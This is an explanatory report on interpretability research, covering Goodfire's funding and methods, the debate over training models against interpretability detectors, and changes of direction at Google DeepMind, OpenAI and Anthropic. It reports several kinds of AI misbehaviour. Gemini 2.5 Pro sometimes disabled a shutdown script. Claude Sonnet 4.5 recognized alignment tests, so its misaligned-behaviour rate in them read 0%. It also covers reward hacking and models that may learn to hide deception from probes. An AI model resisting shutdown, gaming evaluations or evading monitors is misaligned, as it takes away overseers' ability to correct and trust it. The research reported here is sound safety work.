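OpenAI made a separate $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, an international research fund that the British government helped to set up. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. That would include some theoretical work, but the grant is for alignment research in general.

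## What have venture investors paid interpretability companies to do?

Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells tools for inspecting, monitoring and changing AI models, has announced $207 million of investment since 2024. It mostly offers a partial understanding of a model that helps with a particular problem, and it doesn't promise in any of its three funding announcements to prove how a model will behave.

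### Three rounds in eighteen months

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other named investors | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital | Tools for debugging and editing models |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons | Ember, a platform giving access to a model's internals |
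| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt | A "model design environment" for training, monitoring and scientific discovery |

Goodfire's seed pitch was about debugging. The company promised developers a view inside their models and precise control over the output, which could save them some expensive retraining and a lot of trial and error with prompts (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and from the start it listed reducing catastrophic risks among its aims.

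Eight months later the company had a named product, Ember, and an early partner, the Arc Institute, a research organization that was using Goodfire's tools to extract biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to a report by The Information summarized in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up.

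By its third funding round, Goodfire was presenting itself as a company that would change how people build models. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names two uses for its platform, scientific discovery and the "intentional design" of models. Goodfire also promises to continue basic research. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation pays for academic research on trustworthy AI, invested in this round.

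The $207 million is about 45 times what ARC spent on its ordinary work in 2024, and more than Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. If the $1.25 billion valuation included the new money, the Series B investors bought 12% of Goodfire. Unlike grantmakers, they would profit if another company bought Goodfire at a higher price, even if no one ever explained a large model completely.

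### From editing models to shaping their training

Editing a finished model leaves its training unchanged. Goodfire was already using the phrase "intentional design" in July 2025, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by its chief executive, Eric Ho. The essay discusses a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before release that something felt off, and Ho thought better debugging tools might have helped them find the cause.

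Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training setup and try again. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, says he wants developers to see what each piece of training data is about to teach a model, and to choose which of those lessons it learns.

His example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire begins with the gradient, which indicates how changes inside the network would affect its training score. It then compares the gradient with the features found by a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, the calculation is

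contribution = average over tokens of (feature's activation × overlap between the feature's direction and the gradient).

Suppose the text has two tokens. A pirate-speech feature has an activation of 2 and an overlap of 0.3 on the first token, and is inactive on the second. Its contribution is the average of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 0, which is 0.3. An automatic labelling system has already described each feature in words, so a developer can see from the list that the text would strengthen arithmetic, pirate speech and unintended habits such as starting sentences with "So".

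The developer could then ask for the model to learn the maths but not the pirate talk. McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the data still rewards talking like a pirate and the model learns another way to represent it. He says other algorithms do work, and that their principle is not to fight gradient descent. His essay names several published methods that Goodfire has drawn on but doesn't spell out a full procedure. He imagines that a language model could eventually review every training example and decide, according to a written constitution, which lessons to keep.

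Goodfire's current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. McGrath acknowledges that much is missing, including good ways to interpret gradients and to keep feature labels accurate while training changes the network. He also sees a commercial and scientific advantage in the approach, because it gives interpretability a practical test of whether the tools make training produce the desired result.

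That test is useful but weaker than the one ARC has set itself. A tool could halve a model's mistakes without showing how many remain in untested situations.

### Can a model learn to evade the tools?

If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts, the model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by representing its deception in a form the detector misses. Training rewards both equally. In the second case, the developers have a deceptive model and a detector that can no longer warn them about it. Critics call this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name used in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion on the AI safety forum LessWrong.

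McGrath accepts that simple versions of the idea fail in this way. His main evidence that better versions can work is an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect hallucinations. It then trained the model further using the probe's outputs as rewards, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model.

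The probe reads the activations of the frozen copy, whose weights never change, so the model in training can't improve its score by changing its own activations while writing the same false sentence. It can affect the score only through the text it produces, though it could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy fails to recognize. The training cut hallucinations by half. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that, to the company's surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

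This evidence is encouraging, but hallucinations are a favourable case because researchers can check whether a statement is true, so they would notice if the probe stopped working. They have no comparable way to check a model's hidden intentions, where critics worry most about evasion.

McGrath also proposes training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. The tools used in training have to run constantly, so they would be methods that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, would examine it once before release. This only helps if the two sets of tools miss different things. McGrath points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and he calls all the solutions hypothetical for now.

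The $150 million funding round started an argument on LessWrong after TheManxLoiner asked, in *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, whether it was a big deal for the field. One critic thought it was a mildly big deal, mostly because a company's whole business was now to measure misalignment and train against the measurement. The critic expected this to make interpretability harder overall. They also defended the slow cycle of training and evaluation that McGrath wants to replace, as one of the main reasons to believe that a model's internals haven't been optimized to look good.

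McGrath replied that he would endorse the technique in a risky setting, such as training a leading model, only with a strong solution to the problem of keeping training and testing tools separate. He also committed Goodfire not to work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic welcomed both statements and supported research into the size of the evasion effect, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organization to do it because of its commercial focus and its non-disparagement agreements with employees, some of them secret. McGrath said the default paperwork no longer included them.

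Other participants were less certain that the classic objection applies. One suggested in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply might be structurally different from punishing a model for bad thoughts, but said they didn't know whether the difference mattered. Another argued that some AI designs could safely connect interpretability to rewards, and cited human compassion as a possible precedent.

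ARC has a similar problem, since its plan to train a model on its own risk estimates also means training against an interpretability signal. But ARC wants each estimate to come with an explanation of the model's weights, so that it stays accurate as those weights change. Probes don't have to meet this requirement, and ARC hasn't yet met it for trained language models. The dispute over Goodfire is therefore partly about how good an explanation has to be before anyone can safely optimize against it.

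### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Goodfire's research on parameter decomposition is closer to rigorous interpretability than the rest of its work. Unlike sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's activations, parameter decomposition breaks up its weights.

A small example shows the idea. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weight matrix is the sum of two simpler ones:

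[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3],

where a semicolon starts a new row. When the second input is zero, you can remove the second part without changing the output. In a trained network the parts are mixed together and nobody knows them beforehand, so an algorithm has to find them.

SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes Goodfire's method, known as SPD, as removing components one by one to see whether the output changes. That conveys the basic test, but removing one component at a time would miss backups. If two parts do the same job, the output survives the loss of either and changes only when both are gone. SPD stands for stochastic parameter decomposition, and it gets around this by weakening many parts at once in random combinations:

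1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices. Each one looks for a single pattern in its input and adds a single pattern to its output.
2. For every input, use a small helper network to give each part an importance between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its importance and 1. A part with importance 0.25 might keep anywhere from a quarter to all of its strength, while a part with importance 1 stays intact.
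4. Run the weakened network and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the parts and the helper networks so that the outputs match, the parts still add up to the original weights, and as few parts as possible are important on any one input.

After training, the important parts for an input are a candidate explanation of what the network did with it.

Requiring the parts to add up to the original weights is attractive for anyone who wants a proof, because the decomposition can then account for the whole matrix. A sparse autoencoder usually leaves some of the activation unexplained, and small leftovers of this kind ruined the guarantees in the compact-proofs experiment. The parts of a weight decomposition are also mathematically simple, as were some of the matrix approximations that shortened those proofs.

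The algorithm checks the parts only on sampled inputs and random combinations, so it doesn't prove that the decomposition is correct. An untested input could depend on a part that the helper network had marked as unimportant. A guarantee would require a bound on that error for every input, or at least a good estimate of how often it occurs.

The first demonstrations of SPD, in 2025, used toy networks. In February 2026, McGrath still listed parameter decomposition among the techniques Goodfire needed to develop. That month, Goodfire also published an engineering guide to collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Recording activations at that size is mainly an engineering problem, whereas parameter decomposition requires training a new set of parts for every weight matrix in the network.

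### What a partial explanation is good for

Goodfire's best-known scientific result came from a model that Prima Mente, a healthcare company, built to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. According to SiliconANGLE, Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on fragment length, and the existing literature had no data on whether length was useful for diagnosis. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large AI model of this kind.

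Researchers don't need a complete account of the model to check this finding. Once they suspect that fragment length matters, they can test that by measuring it in patients. An explanation that covers a tenth of what a network does could therefore be very useful to a biologist, but it isn't enough for someone trying to rule out a rare catastrophe, because the cause could lie in the unexplained part.

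Monitoring is similar. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* presented probes that detect reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the intended task. A probe that needs little compute and catches many such cases while an agent is working is a good product. But its measured success rate applies to the kinds of cheating in the researchers' test set, and testing on that sample can't establish the rate for unseen kinds. By that month Goodfire was selling its platform under the name Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

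In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata made the company's boldest claim about understanding language models. He thinks early researchers were wrong to conclude that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he thinks this neuron detects pointy objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

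Cammarata had worked on the same question at OpenAI in 2023, when he interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, provided the judgements about meaning are right. TheZvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that Cammarata's preliminary figure for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, is about 90% of the units he counted, but warns that this isn't directly comparable with the 1.7%.

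Several OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability called the essay historic, while one observer noticed that interpretability researchers mostly thought it was fine. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. He suggested that a neuron for pointy objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

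His example is silly, but the point matters for proofs. Cammarata's percentages can be checked, but they describe neurons one at a time, while a model's behaviour comes from combinations of neurons. Many of the neurons he counts as having one main meaning also have lesser ones. If the percentages hold up, it should be much easier to start explaining a large model. A guarantee would also have to cover the lesser meanings and the 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, about 92,000, that have no single main meaning.

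### Who wanted to buy it

The critic on LessWrong couldn't see how Goodfire would make enough money without selling to the companies that train the largest models. McGrath thought those companies were unlikely to be its main customers. He said each would probably demand exclusive use, and any deal large enough to justify exclusivity would give the buyer a strong reason to build the technology itself. He said Goodfire might still sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless. The critic replied that an acquisition would avoid most of these difficulties and was the usual outcome for this type of start-up.

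OpenAI made such an approach within months. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026 while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their models had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement, according to IT之家, which cites unnamed people familiar with the talks. That price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's management declined because they thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

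This is hard to reconcile with McGrath's description of the leading AI companies as "terrible customers", though an embarrassing series of incidents may have made them better ones. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's interest is evidence that interpretability became valuable to the company when it was in trouble. OpenAI urgently needed to find out why its agents misbehaved, and a partial diagnosis would have been useful.

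The two companies settled on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, where they will watch training runs for known risks and unexpected behaviour and help debug them. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire will also publish them. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but says the access falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to let evaluators see what employees can see.

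Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. It isn't an ideal judge of OpenAI's safety, because OpenAI recently tried to buy it and it hopes to sell to AI developers. The argument about evasion also applies here, in a milder form. If engineers change a training run whenever Goodfire's tools show something bad, they are selecting for models that look good when examined with those tools, although a few human decisions put much less pressure on a model than billions of tokens of automatic reward.

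### Where the researchers came from

McGrath was a senior research scientist at DeepMind, where he founded the mechanistic interpretability team, and then helped start Goodfire. The DeepMind team continued without him and later turned to pragmatic interpretability. Cammarata had already left OpenAI when he endorsed Goodfire's seed round in 2024. He was then an outsider to the company and saw a gap between research and practical use. He later joined Goodfire, and OpenAI then tried to buy it.

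Goodfire has also drawn on researchers with philanthropic backing. Atticus Geiger, whose interpretability group had a grant from Open Philanthropy, co-wrote the reward-hacking study. His move shows how hard it is to separate philanthropic from venture funding, since a grant may pay to train people whom venture investors later fund.

A company like this can pay researchers to do basic research, such as parameter decomposition, but they also work close to customers who want results on their own models. A theorist at ARC can spend a year studying random networks without having to explain how the results would be used.

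### Proving things about software instead

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, listed first and second on the compact-proofs paper, later founded Theorem, which applies proofs to ordinary software. The company builds AI tools that check whether code does what it should, and it raised a $6 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures. Its pitch to investors is that AI systems write code faster than people can review it.

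It is far easier to prove things about software than about a neural network. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting routine must do (return the same items in order), and someone usually designed each part of the code for a purpose. There is no equally exact statement of what a chatbot should do, and nobody designed its weights. Existing proof tools can also handle programs of a useful size, whereas the compact proofs covered only tiny networks.

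The move could mean that Gross and Agrawal lost faith in proofs about networks, or only that they found a problem where proofs were already useful and customers would pay for them. Either way, verified software would help with AI safety, for instance by making it harder for an AI agent to break out of the system that contains it, though it would not help researchers understand why the agent tried.

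## Why did interpretability teams at the AI companies change direction?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and had turned to pragmatic interpretability. This approach applies partial understanding of models to specific safety problems and measures progress on objective tasks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons for the change. The team was disappointed by the limited progress of ambitious interpretability research, including its own, and newer models had begun to misbehave in ways that researchers could study directly.

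Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had already changed his mind by July 2025. He no longer saw a way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level ones, and he wanted to combine partial understanding with other safeguards. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, describes the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

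### A year of better scores

In April 2024, Google DeepMind gave the team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and doing more basic science on them. An SAE approximates a list of activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Here x₀ is a fixed starting point, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. There are many more features than numbers in x, but most of the strengths should be zero at any one time. The standard training method encourages this by minimizing

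squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M),

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers mostly compared SAEs on two scores. They counted the active features on a typical input, and they measured how well the language model still worked when they replaced its real activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

The penalty on strengths also makes the SAE underestimate them. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is also 1, training minimizes (1 − f)² + f, which gives f = 1/2, half the true strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, solved this by using one calculation to decide which features are active and another to estimate their strengths, and penalizing only the first. In models with up to 7 billion weights, their gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard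 SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, reported still better reconstructions from SAEs that ignore a feature unless its strength passes a threshold.

It was unclear whether the new SAEs helped anyone understand a model. A small double-blind study with expert raters found gated features about as interpretable as the old ones and could not establish which were better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same conclusion from that study. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what researchers could do with a smaller error. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

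### Trying SAEs on practical tasks

The team then looked for a useful task that SAEs could do better than simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They compared a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations and flags a request if the total is high enough, with a probe that used only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

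They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Both sets included jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

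The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered performance by less than 0.003 on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the improved one. The SAE had lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Someone trying to estimate rare failures therefore can't rely on a small average error on familiar data, because the error may be larger on other inputs.

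Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They imagined a practitioner who, for each task, picks whichever of five standard methods does best on validation data. They added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's results on fresh test data improved. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse.

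SAEs were unlikely to outperform other methods under such easy conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions.

Ordinary probes also generally performed better in eight more tests that changed the type of input. One SAE feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description was reasonable for the text it had been checked against, but it suggested a more general concept than the feature detected.

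The results also depended heavily on which methods the SAE probes were compared with. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that could use every token won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave ordinary probes a good way to use every token too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared after the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

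Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including both of Google DeepMind's. Reconstructions had improved over that period, but the newer designs were only slightly better for this practical use, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What the SAE results count against

The experiments are much stronger evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts than against using them to discover unexpected ones. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so they corrected the data. The correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clue, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

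Kantamneni and colleagues found mistakes in a standard grammar dataset when one SAE feature kept responding to sentences that were labelled grammatical but often weren't. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the researchers found them first with the SAE, which made them easier to notice.

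One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* doubted that even an ideal SAE would do best in this kind of test. Smith and colleagues have a similar doubt about their own experiment. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect list of those concepts would make a poor detector. Or the SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

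Google DeepMind made research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority in early 2025. Smith and colleagues say their own results alone did not justify this, but other groups had also been disappointed when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer them. The team thought researchers had probably over-invested in SAEs, but it expected SAEs to remain useful for some purposes.

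Google DeepMind also reports that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The error that makes SAEs hard to use in proofs therefore contains real structure. The team would prefer to judge ambitious research by how much it helps with practical tasks instead of by its approximation error, but a method could help with those tasks without providing a guarantee.

### How a pragmatic project works

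Most pragmatic projects begin with a safety problem that researchers can't study directly because it concerns future models. They choose a proxy task, which is a measurable problem in a current model where success would be evidence of progress. For example, someone who wants to find hidden goals in future AI systems could train a model to have a secret goal and ask researchers who don't know the goal to discover it. But proxy tasks can mislead researchers. For instance, a lie detector that only detects explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but still miss a careful liar.

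The team also allows curiosity-driven projects, but it aims to check after about two weeks whether they have produced anything that a test can confirm. It tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers asked it not to resist. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

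Experiences like this changed the team's idea of rigour. Its members used to think that studying a network's internals was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. They now think rigour comes mostly from trying to prove a hypothesis wrong and weighing several kinds of evidence. The shutdown experiment meets that standard, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour stopped. It doesn't estimate how often Gemini would resist a shutdown in untested situations.

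Two of the team's preferences make proof-based work less attractive. It wants research to pay off within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five, because advanced AI might arrive that soon. It also wants a particularly convincing case for studying toy models or very small language models, since the findings may not carry over to leading models. Current compact proofs and ARC's estimates are almost all about such networks, though ARC sees them as a necessary first step.

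### The model that recognized its tests

Google DeepMind's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers found signs of test awareness inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These features became active when researchers showed the model emails meant to tempt it into blackmail.

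Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then tried to make the model behave as if it were in ordinary use. Nanda describes the method as comparing the model's activations on two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user". The difference between them is a steering vector:

v = activations on the test prompt − activations on the real-use prompt.

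During the alignment tests, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations. References to being tested then appeared much less often in the model's outputs, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers also steered the model with SAE features. Google DeepMind says these features did not work better than the best simple vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. It had expected SAEs to make this sort of task easier.

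Lindsey's team did not know how the model recognized a test, but they had still found that the 0% result was unreliable. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, since the model might have passed them only because it recognized them as tests.

The 8% figure doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because it comes from contrived scenarios and the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness. The result also depends on the choice of vector, since several others completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to commit blackmail. A vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the behaviour it was supposed to uncover. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened here, but says researchers need to check for it.

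Anthropic's own conclusions were more cautious. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report on the model, says that researchers don't yet understand the mechanism and that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the effect. Recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The features Anthropic identified explained only a small part of the trial-to-trial variation in the model's behaviour. Whichever way the researchers suppressed test awareness, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least about as well as earlier models, and usually better.

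Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also doubts that test awareness was the main reason for the better scores. He points out that the model improved in realistic situations where it could not tell it was being tested. The steering experiment is therefore good evidence that awareness affected some results, but weak evidence that the model did not really improve.

Later models recognized tests too. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said it was being evaluated, according to the system card, which Willison quotes. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that it had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

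Anthropic wants researchers to examine models' internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. It also wants more realistic tests, because even a perfect understanding of what a model does in an artificial scenario might not justify confidence about how it behaves in the real world. A proof that covered only artificial scenarios would have the same limitation.

### Did the team give up too soon?

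In its post, the Google DeepMind team says that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, but thinks the next researcher to enter the field or choose a new project would probably do more good with a pragmatic approach. The team says it can't easily tell whether too many people were working on complete reverse-engineering. It would welcome a complex method from such work, or from singular learning theory, if the method verifiably worked on an important task.

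The team still thinks the ambitious goal is a long way off. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, sometimes spread across several layers. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Newer systems also generate long chains of randomly sampled text and use outside tools, so there is more to explain than a single pass through the network. These problems would also affect any attempt to prove something about a whole AI agent.

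In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chooses its projects. He thinks that asking how each project will improve the outcome of AI, and whether it will be useful within ten years, steers people away from important scientific discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them.

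The team had partly conceded this point in its post. It said that undirected research might well produce the most important insights, that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do, and that some of the field should keep doing it. But it expected researchers to do too much of it, because many of them enjoy it most. It also thought the hard part was recognizing which difficult ideas deserved years of effort. A check every two weeks would not settle that, but it would at least make continuing a deliberate choice.

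Rohin Shah, a co-author of the team's SAE research, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, although people might not be able to know beforehand that the methods would work.

Ngo wants more research that would tell people beforehand. He accepts that an engineering approach could reduce the risk, but he thinks this would take luck and doesn't want to rely on it. This is the disagreement that matters most for rigorous interpretability, because a proof or a reliable estimate would provide that advance knowledge. If Shah is right, a developer could make AI safe enough without the knowledge, and the value of having it would depend on how much work it took to obtain.

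Another commenter questioned whether curiosity was a good guide, since it had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field stopped trying to do this when it turned to deep learning and easily measured results.

Some critics had never expected the ambitious programme to work. One said they had left interpretability out of a survey of unsolved safety problems for this reason, called the outcome entirely foreseeable, and blamed a culture of "genius worship" in the field. The prediction deserves some credit, but it was too general to show which uses of SAEs would fail. Researchers learned that in 2025 by comparing SAEs with simpler methods.

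Within days, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that the field was making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. He also thinks understanding a mechanism helps most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. A pragmatic researcher could agree with this and still question how long it would take to reach that understanding.

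Google DeepMind also denies that the team changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and says the team has a lot of freedom to choose its work. Outsiders can't easily check this, but people with no ties to an AI company had made similar arguments for pragmatic research, and the SAE experiments give a plausible scientific reason for the change. The post doesn't mention any cut in staff or budget. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* advertises for researchers in applied interpretability, so the team's safety colleagues were recruiting for practical work around the time SAEs lost priority.

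### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI went through a more visible reorganization, for different reasons. In 2023 it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, but neither complaint was about whether interpretability could succeed.

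OpenAI continued to do interpretability research. In June 2024 its researchers described an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. In November 2025 they published work on small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part of the network connects to only a few others. In one of these models, they found a small circuit that finishes a piece of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The model could still do this when they disabled everything outside the circuit.

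This is a test by intervention, not a proof, but networks designed to be easier to interpret avoid some of the tangle that makes ordinary networks hard to explain. However, they need far more computation than ordinary networks with similar abilities. Google DeepMind acknowledges some progress on them but sees no sign that they will become efficient enough for leading models.

Anthropic has pursued both detailed explanations and practical audits. In March 2025 its researchers published a method called circuit tracing. They replaced parts of a model with a more readable approximation, then drew a graph of how its features influenced one another on a particular prompt. In one case, they showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. They estimated that the method gave them a satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

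Such a graph explains how the model handled one prompt, so it can't show how often the model would handle other prompts differently. It can still suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind counts the discovery of planning among the successes of SAEs and related methods, and recommends these graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can already produce them easily.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people in late 2025, also worked on the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.5. Its work is pragmatic, but Lindsey is wary of focusing too much on objective tasks during research and prefers to use them as a final check. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is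 before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak.

Google DeepMind thinks this freer approach suits Lindsey's team because its members have good judgement and are among the first to examine the internals of new Anthropic models. They also have access to private training data, so they are likely to find something interesting. Researchers outside the AI companies rarely have either kind of access, and Google DeepMind advises most of them to set themselves stricter limits.

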